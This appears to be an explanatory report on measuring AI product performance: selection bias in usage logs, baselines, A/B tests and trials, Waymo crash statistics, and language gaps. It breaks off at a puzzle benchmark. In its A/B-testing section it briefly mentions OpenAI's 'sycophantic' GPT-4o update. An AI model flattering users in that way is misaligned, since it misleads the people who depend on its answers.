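Suppose several banks with a total of 10 million customers buy an AI assistant, 1 million of those customers use it, and the vendor says it resolves 86% of customers' questions. The target population seems to be all 10 million customers. The sampling frame is the list from which the vendor draws its cases, here the assistant's logs. Customers who always telephone their bank are in the target population but not in the frame, so no sample of the logs can include them. Selection is the whole process that determines which members of the target population end up in the data.

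Selection biases the result only if the two are related. If each customer tossed a coin to decide whether to use the assistant, the users would represent the other customers very well. But people usually choose a product partly because they expect it to work for them.

### From the target population to the score

A customer has to pass through at least six filters before affecting the vendor's figure.

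| Filter | Likely effect on the score | When the effect may reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Who is offered the product | Raises it, if the vendor launches where it expects the best results | The first buyers have unusually hard problems |
| Who adopts it | Raises it, because people who expect to benefit try it first | People whom other services have failed try it first |
| Who stays | Raises it, because dissatisfied users leave | Satisfied users solve their problem once and don't return |
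| Whose outcome is recorded | Raises it, because people who give up often leave no sign of failure | Failures produce complaints, while satisfied customers just close the window |
| Who leaves a rating | Lowers it, because annoyed users rate more often | The product asks for a rating only after a completed task |
| Which logs are reviewed | Lowers it, if staff mostly read flagged conversations | The vendor leaves out difficult material, such as uploaded files |

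A product's users can change quickly. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues report in *How People Use ChatGPT* that about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025, and that early adopters were disproportionately male but the gap has since narrowed greatly. A score from a product's first year might therefore reflect a rather different group from its current users.

Enthusiasm for AI probably raises the scores in a vendor's logs, but it can lower the result of an experiment that asks people to work without AI. METR (2026) paid software developers to submit tasks, then randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. More developers refused to take part than in METR's earlier trial, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The study therefore missed many of the people and tasks with the most to gain from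 AI. METR estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18% for developers from the earlier trial and by 4% for new recruits, both with wide margins of error, and thinks the true savings were probably larger.

Differences between users who stay and users who leave can also be large. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) studied about 12,000 people who used Bing Copilot, a Microsoft chatbot, in 2024. People who used it on at least 26 days completed more of their tasks than people who used it on ten days or fewer. The gap was about 19 percentage points for summaries and 4 for simple factual questions. Practice explains little of the gap, since the heavy users did better from their first conversations. A vendor that scored only its loyal users would overestimate how well newcomers will do. The size of the gap is uncertain, though, because an AI model labeled which tasks were complete,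 and its labels often differed from those of human raters. It tended to label conversations as incomplete when the user had no clear task and typed only "Hi".

Ratings may be even less representative. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026), a paper from Cisco, reports that users typically rate between 0.5% and 5% of interactions, and that dissatisfied users respond more often. In one deployment, the ratings implied that 34% of answers were good, while the corrected estimate was 83%. The 83% is also doubtful, because it comes from an earlier company filing whose correction method missed the true rate by 26 points when Morandi and Viswanathan tested it on simulated ratings. Their new method came within 4 to 13 points, but its assumptions about how often satisfied and dissatisfied users respond were close to the rates built into the simulation.

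Privacy rules affect which logs a company can review. *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) describes companies' rules at the time for training models on user data. OpenAI used conversations from its free and Plus plans unless the user opted out, but did not use business customers' conversations by default. Google excluded paying users' prompts but still used their feedback. A vendor that applied similar rules to its evaluations would learn mostly about consumers.

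Outsiders who can't get a vendor's logs sometimes use public ones such as WildChat, but these have their own selection problem. Hicke and Tomlinson found that even WildChat's occasional users devoted 14.5% of their conversations to programming, compared with 5.1% for occasional users of Bing Copilot.

### Why a million users can be worth 44

A vendor might reply that with a million users, such differences will average out. A larger sample does reduce random error, but it doesn't remove the effect of selection. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, expresses the error of any sample average as a product of three terms:

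error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

- The error is the average in the data minus the average in the target population.
- f is the share of the target population that is in the data. With 1 million people out of 10 million, it is 0.1.
- σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the outcome, which measures how much the outcome varies from person to person. For a yes-or-no outcome with a true rate of p, it is √(p(1 − p)), so a rate of 80% gives 0.4.
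- ρ (rho) is the correlation, across the whole target population, between being in the data and having a good outcome. It is positive if people with good outcomes are more likely to be in the data.

The equation is exact if the recorded outcomes are correct. We can derive it by giving each person a value R, which is 1 if they are in the data and 0 if not, and an outcome G. The average of G in the data is the population average of R × G, divided by f. Subtracting the population average of G leaves the covariance of R and G, divided by f. That covariance equals ρ × √(f(1 − f)) × σ, and dividing it by f gives Meng's equation.

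Suppose the assistant would resolve the questions of 80% of the 10 million customers if they all used it, and that ρ is 0.05. The error is 0.05 × 3 × 0.4, or 0.06, so the resolution rate in the logs will be 86%. The usual margin of error for a million people is less than a tenth of a percentage point, so this wrong figure would look very precise.

A correlation of only 0.05 is enough to produce the six-point error, and the behaviour behind it would be unremarkable. Of the 8 million customers the assistant would serve well, 860,000 (10.75%) use it, compared with 140,000 (7%) of the 2 million it would fail.

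A random sample with the same typical error would need only about 44 people. Meng's formula for this effective sample size is approximately f/(1 − f) × 1/ρ², which here is 1/9 × 400. If ρ stayed the same, the effective sample size would rise to 100 if the number of users doubled, and to 400 if half of all customers used the assistant.

The result depends heavily on ρ. Meng estimates from a large survey that ρ was about −0.005 for willingness to report that one would vote for Donald Trump in 2016. At that ρ, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, would be about as accurate as answers from 400 people drawn at random. If ρ were 0.005 for the bank customers, the million users would be equivalent to a random sample of about 4,400 people, and the error would be 0.6 points, which most buyers could accept.

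Product ratings could have a much larger ρ. If Cisco's figures of 34% and 83% were both right, and users rated between 0.5% and 5% of interactions, ρ would be between about −0.09 and −0.3.

The vendor cannot calculate ρ from its own data, because R has the same value for everyone in the data. The vendor also needs a figure for the whole target population from an outside source. Pollsters get that figure from the election result, but most vendors never get one.

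### Large surveys that missed the vaccination rate

The COVID-19 vaccination campaign gave statisticians an unusual chance to check big datasets against official records. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared estimates from three online surveys with the CDC's count of US adults who had received a first dose.

| Survey | Typical number of responses | How it reached people | Error by mid-May 2021 |
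|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | Through Facebook, among its active users | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 per round | By text or email, where the Census Bureau had contact details | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 per round | Through a panel recruited by post, with tablets and internet access for people who had none at home | 4.2 points |

The smallest survey was the most accurate, and its margin of error included the official rate in 10 of 11 rounds. In April the Facebook survey was only as accurate as a random sample of fewer than 10 people. A 17-point error in a survey of that size implies a ρ of only about 0.01.

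Education is part of the explanation. People with no schooling beyond high school made up 39% of US adults but only 21% of the Facebook survey, even after weighting by age and gender, and they were less likely to be vaccinated. But the Census survey was weighted by education and race, and it still overestimated the vaccination rate by more than ten points. Weighting corrects only for measured characteristics. The Census survey also left out about a fifth of households because the bureau had no phone number or email address for them, and Bradley and colleagues warn that bias at a single stage like this can greatly affect the final result.

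Bradley and colleagues examined three other small or medium-sized surveys, and two of those also missed the official rate. They don't conclude that small surveys are inherently better.

Large samples have misled people elsewhere. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) reports that in India, about 25,000 responses to the international version of the Facebook survey gave less accurate results than about 2,700 responses to a designed survey. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) finds a similar pattern in a poll before the 2024 US presidential election. The poll's estimates of Trump's vote fell within their expected range in small states such as Vermont and Wyoming, but missed by more than ten times the standard error in California and Texas, which had some of the largest samples.

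The operators of the Facebook survey objected to an early version of Bradley and colleagues' study. In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) accept that their survey overestimated vaccination, but say they designed it to detect changes and compare places. A biased survey can do both if the bias stays about the same over time and across places. The survey's ranking of the states agreed poorly with the CDC's in late March, when few adults were eligible for a vaccine and the states had similar rates, but agreed well by early May. Reinhart and Tibshirani calculate that by summer a random sample would have needed 15,000 to 20,000 people to rank the states as accurately. Bradley and colleagues also found that the rankings improved, but point out that the survey exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising.

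Both sides have a point, and the operators' argument could help vendors. Logs from unrepresentative users can show whether a product is improving if the bias stays steady, but it may not. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* found that seven of the eight earliest vaccination surveys in Germany underestimated the vaccination rate, while most later ones overestimated it. A product's users can also change. Over six months, Bing Copilot's overall completion rate rose by roughly three times as much as individual users' rates did, because people who joined later behaved differently. A manager looking at the overall rate could easily have credited the software with most of that rise.

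### How an average hides a group

Even when a sample represents all users well, the overall accuracy measured on it can be misleading for some of them. If an assistant is 92% accurate for 95% of its users and 60% accurate for the other 5%, its overall accuracy is 90.4% (0.95 × 92 + 0.05 × 60). A bank whose customers mostly resemble the smaller group should expect accuracy close to 60%.

The average can rise while the smaller group's results get worse. If a new version reached 94% for the large group but fell to 40% for the small one, the vendor could truthfully report an improvement from 90.4% to 91.3%.

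The result also depends on whether the vendor averages over users or over conversations. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in another paper called *How People Use ChatGPT*, collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The median user had 60 conversations, and the mean was 162. A quarter had 15 or fewer, and another quarter had 193 or more. In an average over conversations, someone with 193 counts almost 13 times as much as someone with 15. If heavy users also get better results, as they seemed to with Bing Copilot, that average will be better than the typical user's results.

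What people ask about can matter as much as their age, country or language. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella sorted the conversations using OpenAI's 24 topics and found that these hid some uses that were common locally, such as religious questions in Nigeria and Pakistan, and translation between Urdu and English in Pakistan. A vendor that reported accuracy only by such broad topics could miss a serious weakness in one of these uses.

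### A sample that can support the claim

A better design starts with a written description of the target population and of who is left out. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella do this well. They recruited people through Clickworker, a website for small paid online jobs, and say their results describe active, digitally literate ChatGPT users who can be reached there, not whole countries. They also note that their data exclude people who use AI mainly through WhatsApp or a search engine.

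The vendor then divides the population into groups that may get different results, and draws a random sample within each, a method known as stratified sampling. For a 95% margin of error of d, the number of cases needed from a large group is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the expected rate. Estimating a rate near 80% to within 5 points takes about 246 cases, and a rate near 60% takes 369. A vendor that has no idea what to expect should plan for 385, the number needed at 50%. These figures are for describing one group, and comparing groups takes more.

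A plain random sample often includes too few people from small groups. Among 1,000 users, about 50 would come from the 5% group, and a 60% accuracy rate for them would have a margin of error of almost 14 points. The vendor could instead oversample the small group by taking 250 users from it and 750 from the large one. The margin would then be about 6 points for the small group and 2 for the large one. To calculate the overall accuracy, the vendor has to weight each group by its true share of users. Otherwise it would report about 84% instead of 90.4%.

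Most Bing Copilot users are active on only a few days, so Hicke and Tomlinson sampled about 250 users for each number of active days from 1 to 49, and about 250 more with 50 or more, to have enough heavy users to study. They drew a separate random sample of conversations to describe the chatbot's overall traffic.

### Many cases from few users or sites

The formula for n assumes that the cases are independent, but conversations with the same person tend to be alike. Hicke and Tomlinson found that people's habits with the chatbot changed very little over time. If a vendor takes m conversations from each user, it should multiply n by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where r measures how similar one user's results are, from 0 (no more alike than results from different users) to 1 (identical). With 20 conversations per user and an r of 0.1, the multiplier is 2.9, so the vendor needs about 714 conversations instead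 of 246.

The problem is often worse with sites, because each one can contribute thousands of cases and, as Van Calster and colleagues stress, performance varies between them. Suppose a vendor tests a tool on 5,000 patients at each of two hospitals, and r is only 0.01. The 10,000 patients would then provide about as much information as 196 independent ones. Adding patients at those two hospitals would hardly help, but adding more hospitals would, even with far fewer patients from each.

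### People who don't use the product

Claims that cover non-users need a separate study, since the logs contain no results for them. In the banking example, the vendor could ask the banks to draw customers at random from their full lists, invite those who have never used the assistant to try it with a real question, and check whether it resolved the problem. Some would refuse, so the vendor should also report how many did and how they differed from those who agreed.

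Such people can be expensive to reach, and a small number may not change the result much. One round of the Axios–Ipsos survey included 21 people whom the company had supplied with internet access. Leaving them out would have raised the estimated vaccination rate by only half a percentage point. But the researchers could not have known this without recruiting them.

### When present users are enough

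A vendor could reply that it never meant to describe all 10 million customers and needs to know only about the people it serves now. Sperrin, Riley and colleagues (2022) offer some support for this in *Targeted validation*, where they argue that researchers should test a medical prediction model on the patients it is meant for. For a tool that helps diagnose heart attacks at one hospital in Manchester, results from other hospitals add little. A careful internal validation may be enough if the development data were large and represented that hospital's patients.

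Meng's equation leads to the same conclusion. If the target population is the million current users and the vendor has a correct outcome for every one of them, f is 1 and the error is zero. A random sample of those users would also be adequate, but ratings from the 2% who chose to respond would not.

Evidence about present users is enough to support a claim such as "the assistant resolved 86% of the questions it received in May". If a bank also knows how the alternatives perform, this evidence can help it decide whether to keep the assistant for the customers who already use it. The evidence is not enough if the bank plans to close its telephone line and send everyone to the assistant, because that decision mostly affects people who have so far avoided it. The same problem arises when an employer tests a tool with volunteers and then makes it compulsory for all staff.

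Sperrin and colleagues use the term "validation gap" for the difference between the people a system was tested on and the people it is meant for. They recommend describing the gap openly and, where possible, re-weighting the results. Re-weighting is harder when the new users live in another country. Some gap in time always remains because people use a product after it is tested, so the vendor should recheck a claim about "our users" when many new people join.

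## Compared with what?

A bank that knows an AI assistant resolves 86% of its customers' questions also needs a baseline before it can tell whether to buy the assistant. The right baseline depends on what the bank has to decide.

### Choosing a baseline

The table lists six possible baselines for a customer-service assistant, with invented results on the same set of questions. The assistant working alone resolves 80% of the questions.

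| Baseline | Decision it informs | Share resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Current practice, including customers who hang up while waiting | Whether to adopt the assistant at all | 78% |
| Human workers alone | Whether the assistant could replace them | 84% |
| Human workers using the assistant | Whether to keep people involved | 91% |
| A simple rule, such as a keyword search of the help pages | Whether AI is worth its price | 75% |
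| Last year's version | Whether to upgrade | 72% |
| A rival product | Which product to buy | 83% |

The vendor could truthfully advertise an eight-point improvement on last year's version. But a bank choosing between products would want to know that the rival does better, and a bank with little money might settle for the keyword search, which comes within five points and costs almost nothing. A bank that plans to lay off its staff should know that those staff resolve 91% of questions when using the assistant. The savings in wages might justify losing 11 points, but the bank can't judge that from the 80% figure alone.

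Human baselines can easily mislead because people and AI systems often handle different work. Suppose a bank's assistant answers the 700 simplest of 1,000 questions and passes the other 300 to staff. If the assistant resolves 90% of its questions and staff resolve 75% of theirs, we can't tell which is better, because staff had the harder questions. For a fair comparison, the bank could send a random sample of questions to both and have people grade the answers without knowing which came from the assistant. A vendor that sells in several countries needs such a baseline in each.

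### Before and after a launch

Vendors often compare results before and after a customer starts using their product. Suppose a shop's support teams resolved 70% of questions before they received an assistant and 80% afterwards. The vendor advertises a gain of ten points. Over the same months, however, teams without the assistant went from 70% to 77%, perhaps because the shop had simplified its refund policy. The gain to credit to the assistant is

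(80 − 70) − (77 − 70) = 3 points.

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It works only if, without the assistant, the teams that received it would have improved by the same seven points as the others. If they would have improved by nine points anyway, the assistant added only one point.

Managers can easily break this assumption accidentally. They may give a new tool to their most ambitious team, which was already improving, or to a team that has just had a terrible month and would probably have recovered anyway. They may also train staff at the launch, which makes the effects of the training and the tool hard to separate. The shop can check whether the two groups' results moved together in the year before the launch. If they did, the assumption is more believable, though something other than the tool could still have affected only one group afterwards.

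The three points could also be due to chance. With 1,000 questions from each group in each period, the margin of error is more than five points either way, so the assistant might have made no difference or even done harm. The true margin is probably wider, because each team handled many of the questions.

### What an A/B test can establish

A company can avoid the assumption about trends by assigning users at random, in what is called an A/B test. Half of the shop's customers might see the assistant while the other half see the old help page. A new refund policy or a busy Christmas would then affect both halves alike, and a large enough test will balance out differences between customers.

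The result describes the effect of offering the assistant, which is usually smaller than the effect of using it. Suppose 70% of customers in the old group get their problem solved, compared with 72% in the group that sees the assistant, but only 40% of the second group use it. The offer raised the rate by two percentage points. If the offer made no difference to customers who ignored it, the effect on those who used the assistant was five points (2 ÷ 0.4). The vendor shouldn't compare users with non-users within the second group, because those customers chose whether to use the assistant.

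Random assignment can't make up for a poor measure. If the outcome is the time people spend with a product, an A/B test can show whether a change increases that time, but not whether people stay longer because they enjoy the product or because they can't find an answer. OpenAI's A/B test of its sycophantic GPT-4o update had a similar weakness.

Randomisation makes the two groups in a test comparable with each other, but it doesn't make the vendor's users resemble anyone else. If a bank randomises its million app users, the test still leaves out its other nine million customers. Many A/B tests also compare a new version of the system with an old one, so they can't show that either is better than having no AI.

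The two groups can affect each other, too. If the assistant takes simple questions away from the telephone line, customers in the old group will wait less and may get better help. The test would then underestimate the assistant's benefit. A shop could reduce this problem by randomising whole branches, each with its own telephone line, instead of individual customers.

### Guidelines for randomised trials

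Trials that give some people access to AI and withhold it from others need extra precautions. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) contains 33 guidelines for trials that measure how AI affects what people can do. Several of the guidelines would also help a buyer judge a vendor's trial.

Researchers should justify what the control group gets, whether that is no tool, another tool or standard practice, and keep everything else the same for both groups. If the AI group also receives training and a better screen layout, nobody can tell whether the AI, the training or the layout helped.

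A trial should also use the same exact version of the model throughout. If the vendor replaces the model halfway through, the result will be an average of two products. The drawback of fixing the version is that customers may never use it again after the trial. Another option is to withhold the product from a small random group while the vendor keeps updating it. This measures how much the changing product has helped overall, but not how much each version contributed.

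Contamination occurs when people in the control group use AI, which is hard to prevent now that so many tools are free. Suppose AI raises the share of tasks that people complete from 60% to 70%. If 30% of the control group use it, that group will complete 63%, and the measured gain will be seven percentage points instead of ten. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues recommend tracking what participants use but keeping them in their assigned groups for the main analysis. Dropping the people who broke the rules would undo the randomisation.

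Researchers should choose one main measure of success before seeing any results. A trial that tests 20 unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% threshold has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" effect even if the AI has no effect (1 − 0.95²⁰). For new claims about AI's effects, Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues want a threshold of 0.5%, which would cut that chance to about 10% but typically requires about 70% more participants. That seems reasonable for a hospital that is about to change how it treats patients, but a shop that can switch an assistant off the next day could accept weaker evidence.

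Reports should also disclose any support from the company whose product is being tested, including free access to its models. Such support may influence which tasks and outcomes the researchers choose, though it doesn't make a result wrong.

The guidelines are demanding, and small teams may struggle to follow all of them. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether trials that follow the guidelines give more reliable answers.

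### Product performance and people's lives

Two guides for aid organisations and governments distinguish how well an AI product works from whether it improves people's lives. The Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026) sets out four levels of evaluation that 30 experts agreed on. The right-hand column applies them to a hypothetical mathematics tutor.

| Level | Question | Possible evidence |
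|---|---|---|
| Model | Does the AI system perform as intended? | Teachers find its explanations correct |
| Product | Do people use it and keep using it? | Pupils return several times a week |
| User | Does it change what people think, feel or do? | Pupils attempt harder problems by themselves |
| Impact | Does it improve the outcome that matters? | Pupils do better in an exam without the tutor than similar pupils who never had it |

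A vendor's production data are mostly about the product level, with some evidence about the model. Success there doesn't guarantee success further down the table, since pupils might use the tutor every day to have it do their homework. The Center for Global Development says no single lower-level measure reliably predicts long-term outcomes, although a combination of several may stand in while evaluators wait for exam results.

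Its minimum standards are meant to be affordable. At the model level, they require at least 30 to 50 test cases that cover important kinds of use, with experts reviewing the answers. Such a test can catch common faults, but a system with a failure rate of almost 6% could still give 50 answers without a failure. At the impact level, the standards require a comparison group, enough people to measure the main outcomes, and either one frozen version of the system or a small number of versions.

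J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised evaluations of social programmes, makes a similar distinction in its *AI Evidence Playbook* (2026). It warns that engagement and technical data alone aren't enough to establish whether people learn more, earn more or become healthier. It recommends testing AI against alternatives without AI, which matters because a school could spend the same money on textbooks or teaching assistants. Few such studies have been completed, so vendors commonly lack one. A vendor without one can still sell an AI tutor on the accuracy of its explanations, as long as it doesn't promise better exam results.

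### Why crash counts don't rank self-driving companies

Some products are hard to test in a randomised trial. Serious crashes are so rare that a robotaxi company would have to randomly assign an enormous number of trips to its cars or human drivers. Instead, researchers have to build the human baseline from existing records, and the records about the automated cars also have problems.

California has collected reports of disengagements, when an automated system stops driving during a test, often because a human takes over. A low rate might mean the system drives well, the company tests on quiet roads, or its test drivers are slow to intervene. Lin and colleagues note that the state's motor vehicle department describes these reports as records of each company's activity, not as comparisons between companies. The reports also left out testing in other states, on private roads and in simulation.

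Since 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required operators to report crashes but not mileage. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) counted 64 driverless crashes by Waymo and 41 by Cruise between 2021 and 2024 that someone might have reported to the police. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, but Cruise's figures were not available in a usable form, so the counts can't show which company crashed more often per mile.

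Crash counts can also mislead. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that Waymo enters "none" as the type of driver for a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator. A search of the 2021–2024 records for "none" therefore returns 456 crashes, 455 of them Waymo's. Towing is a poor sign of damage, because companies tow any car that can't resume driving itself. In 791 crashes only the automated car needed a tow, compared with 159 in which the other party did.

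### How Waymo built its human baseline

Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several US cities, compares its crashes per mile with those of human drivers in the same areas. It bases the human rate on police records and official mileage for passenger vehicles, leaves out freeways, and makes three further adjustments.

It counts vehicles in crashes instead of crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide. There has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. An automated car that also crashed once in 100 miles would look twice as dangerous as the humans if someone compared it with the rate of one crash in 200 miles.

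Waymo also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since crashes are more common in dense areas. Finally, it corrects for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police, which raises the human rate by about 47% (100/68 ≈ 1.47).

By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in the five cities it analyses. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the human baseline of 3.77. They were in about 3 crashes with a serious injury or a death, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 expected at the human baseline rate.

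In September 2026 Waymo called the data "unequivocal" and said that at least 841 people had avoided injuries. That estimate is the difference between the baseline injury rate and Waymo's, multiplied by the mileage, so it depends on every adjustment to the baseline. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the estimate would fall to roughly 510 people and the reduction in the injury rate to about 74%. The benefit would still be large, but "unequivocal" is too strong when one assumption changes the estimate this much.

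The comparison also depends on which outcome is measured. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying that its robotaxis are "more than 10 times safer than the average human driver". In the June figures, the human rate is about 20 times Waymo's for serious-injury crashes but less than 6 times for all injury crashes.

### An outside check

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger did their study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers. They read the account of every reported crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about it. At least two of the three had to agree, or all three discussed the case. This made Waymo's crashes roughly comparable to the human crashes in police records, without estimating how many crashes humans leave unreported.

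Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, and human drivers had 4.06. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). It was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure was based on two crashes.

For injury crashes, the study came remarkably close to Waymo's own result despite using a very different baseline.

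| | Waymo's analysis | IIHS study |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Through June 2026 | 2021 to 2024 |
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | About 50 million |
| Area for the human baseline | Counties, weighted by where Waymo drives | Whole urban areas, unweighted |
| Correction for unreported human injury crashes | Yes | No |
| Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo and human | 0.67 and 3.77 (82% lower) | 0.28 and 1.49 (81% lower) |
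| The same for San Francisco | 0.67 and 6.71 (90% lower) | 0.31 and 1.27 (76% lower) |

Waymo's human baseline for San Francisco is more than five times as high as the one in the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues. Much of the difference is probably because the IIHS study included Oakland and other surrounding areas where Waymo hardly drove. The IIHS baseline may therefore be too low for the crowded streets that Waymo's cars used. Comparing Waymo's newer crash rate with the IIHS baseline would give a reduction of only 47%, but that would mix two ways of counting injuries.

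The study's questions, analysis and publication are independent of Waymo, but its data is less so. Waymo supplied the mileage and wrote the crash accounts, although federal law requires it to report the crashes. Teoh and Kidd have also worked with Waymo researchers on a checklist for such studies. An auditor with access to the cars' mileage records could provide most of the independence the study lacks.

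One comparison doesn't require mileage data. In rear-end crashes above a certain severity, Jang found that driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle hit them from behind. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. Driverless cars could also produce this pattern by braking abruptly and getting hit more often, but there was no sign of this in the data. The comparison supports the view that the cars rarely drive into others, though it can't show how often they crash.

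### Objections to the human baseline

Average drivers include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* describes two stricter baselines. One is a driver who is always alert and unimpaired, which Waymo uses in some of its other research. The other is the "careful and competent" driver favoured by Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies self-driving safety. A careful driver would slow down near a chaotic school entrance, while one who is only alert might rely on quick reactions.

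Waymo replies that the average driver is the right baseline for measuring how its cars change the status quo, and that nobody records how many miles alert drivers cover. That baseline is useful to a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis, because they will replace trips by all sorts of drivers. It is less useful to a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a ride with a sober friend.

Newer cars are a stricter baseline that researchers can measure. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo's injury claims were 92% lower than those for all human-driven vehicles and 90% lower than those for the latest human-driven models, so better safety equipment explains little of Waymo's advantage.

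Empty cars explain more of the difference. About half of the driverless Waymo cars in the IIHS study's crashes had nobody inside, so fewer people could get hurt. Jang looked at the share of fairly serious crashes that injured anyone, across all the driverless companies. The share was 28% for driverless cars and 66% for human drivers, but 44% for driverless cars with passengers. Empty cars therefore accounted for about 42% of the gap between driverless cars and human drivers. They benefit public safety, unless robotaxis driving around without passengers add much traffic, but they don't make a passenger any safer.

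Deaths are too rare for a confident answer. The New Republic's *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* quotes Koopman as saying that "no one has enough data to know anything about fatalities yet". The IIHS figures support him. At the human rate, a fleet would have about one fatal crash in 50 million miles, and about a third of the time it would have none. Even in 271 million miles, it would have only about six. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* objects to treating such gaps as ignorance about safety in general, since many measures of harm put Waymo's rate 80% to 90% below that of humans. Both can be right, because the strong evidence is on injuries, not deaths.

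Crash rates also miss dangerous behaviour that happens to hurt nobody. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* reports that Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles in 2026 after some entered closed construction zones on freeways. None of the 13 incidents it describes caused a crash or an injury, so they would not have changed Waymo's rates.

All these results come from one company in particular cities, mostly without snow or freeway driving. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) accepts that the cars are safer than human drivers on a limited scale, but warns that the current data collection system could not track a large expansion. Teoh and colleagues want every operator to report its mileage by month and place. Until that happens, the public will have to take a rival's claim that its cars are safer than people on trust, because outsiders can't calculate the crash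 rate.

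## How much does AI performance vary across languages and cultures?

An AI product can do worse in a new country because the model handles the local language less well or because it doesn't account for local customs. Tests from 2026 show that both happen. The gaps vary widely. The same model can score about equally well in English and Hindi on one task and differ by 50 percentage points on another. Part of a gap may come from the test itself, since the questions, their difficulty or their layout often change with the language.

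### One text in 18 languages

The cleanest comparison changes only the language of a text. In *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, da Silva and Eicher (2026) asked five models questions about the same 150 articles in 18 languages, with some gaps for Basque. The questions, answers and reference answers were all in English, so a model had to read the other language but not write in it. The articles came from the online library of the Jehovah's Witnesses, whose human translators work in many languages that AI tests usually omit, such as Fon (Benin) and Aymara (the Andes).

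The score, called token F1, measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer. Suppose a 12-word answer and an 8-word reference have six words in common. Half of the answer's words match, and they cover three-quarters of the reference, so the score is 2 × 0.5 × 0.75 / (0.5 + 0.75), or 0.6. A correct answer in different words can score badly, so the average of 0.456 for English articles doesn't mean the models got 46% of the questions right.

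| Language of the article | Average score | Drop from English |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.456 | – |
| Swahili | 0.411 | 0.045 |
| Portuguese | 0.395 | 0.061 |
| Average of 16 languages (all except English and Portuguese) | 0.379 | 0.077 |
| Fon | 0.352 | 0.104 |
| Aymara | 0.347 | 0.109 |
| Ayacucho Quechua | 0.336 | 0.120 |

Da Silva and Eicher report that the 16 languages averaged 0.077 below English and 0.016 below Portuguese, which they used as a reference point because it has plenty of digital text. Portuguese itself was 0.061 below English, so the gap with Portuguese leaves out most of the loss.

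Some of the English advantage may come from the scoring. A model can copy the author's phrase from an English article, but it has to translate from any other language and may use a synonym that doesn't match the reference. This could help explain why scores are so much lower even for Portuguese, and why the gap was 0.242 on questions that ask for a phrase from the text but only 0.044 on questions about the author's purpose. But copying can't explain why Quechua did so much worse than Swahili, because the models had to translate from both.

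A small additional test suggests that the models did have trouble reading some languages. Four of them scored 0.285 on 36 questions without seeing the article. An English article raised the score by 0.147, a Portuguese one by 0.087 and a Fon one by only 0.006. The models therefore got almost nothing from the Fon text. Their total score with it was still about two-thirds of their score with the English text, so a modest drop in score can hide a nearly complete failure to understand.

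Religious articles translated from English are unlike a bank's messages, but Fon, Aymara and Quechua again came last on FLORES-200, a separate collection of translated texts, where three of the models had an average gap of 0.136. When human raters compared two answers from the same model to the same question, they preferred the one based on the language with more digital resources in 85 of 138 clear choices. The raters disagreed too much about single answers for those ratings to add much.

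The average drop ranged from 0.062 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra to 0.101 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, which had the highest English score. A buyer who chose by English results would have picked the model with the largest drop. But a large drop doesn't always mean a poor result. Claude's average in the 16 languages was about 0.388, slightly above the average for all five models.

The study measures only reading. An Aymara speaker would normally ask the question in Aymara and want the answer in Aymara, which gives the model two more chances to make a mistake.

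### Gaps that appear only on harder tasks

AI performance can also differ between languages on tasks that need little reading or world knowledge. *XLGoBench* (Jain, Jyothi and colleagues, 2026) contains five kinds of logic puzzle that a computer can generate at any length. In one, the model gets a map of rooms and keys and works out where a given sequence of keys leads. In another, it ranks players from their match results. A few short templates generate every puzzle, and native speakers checked the translations. The researchers tested four models in seven languages, using about 140,000 prompts.

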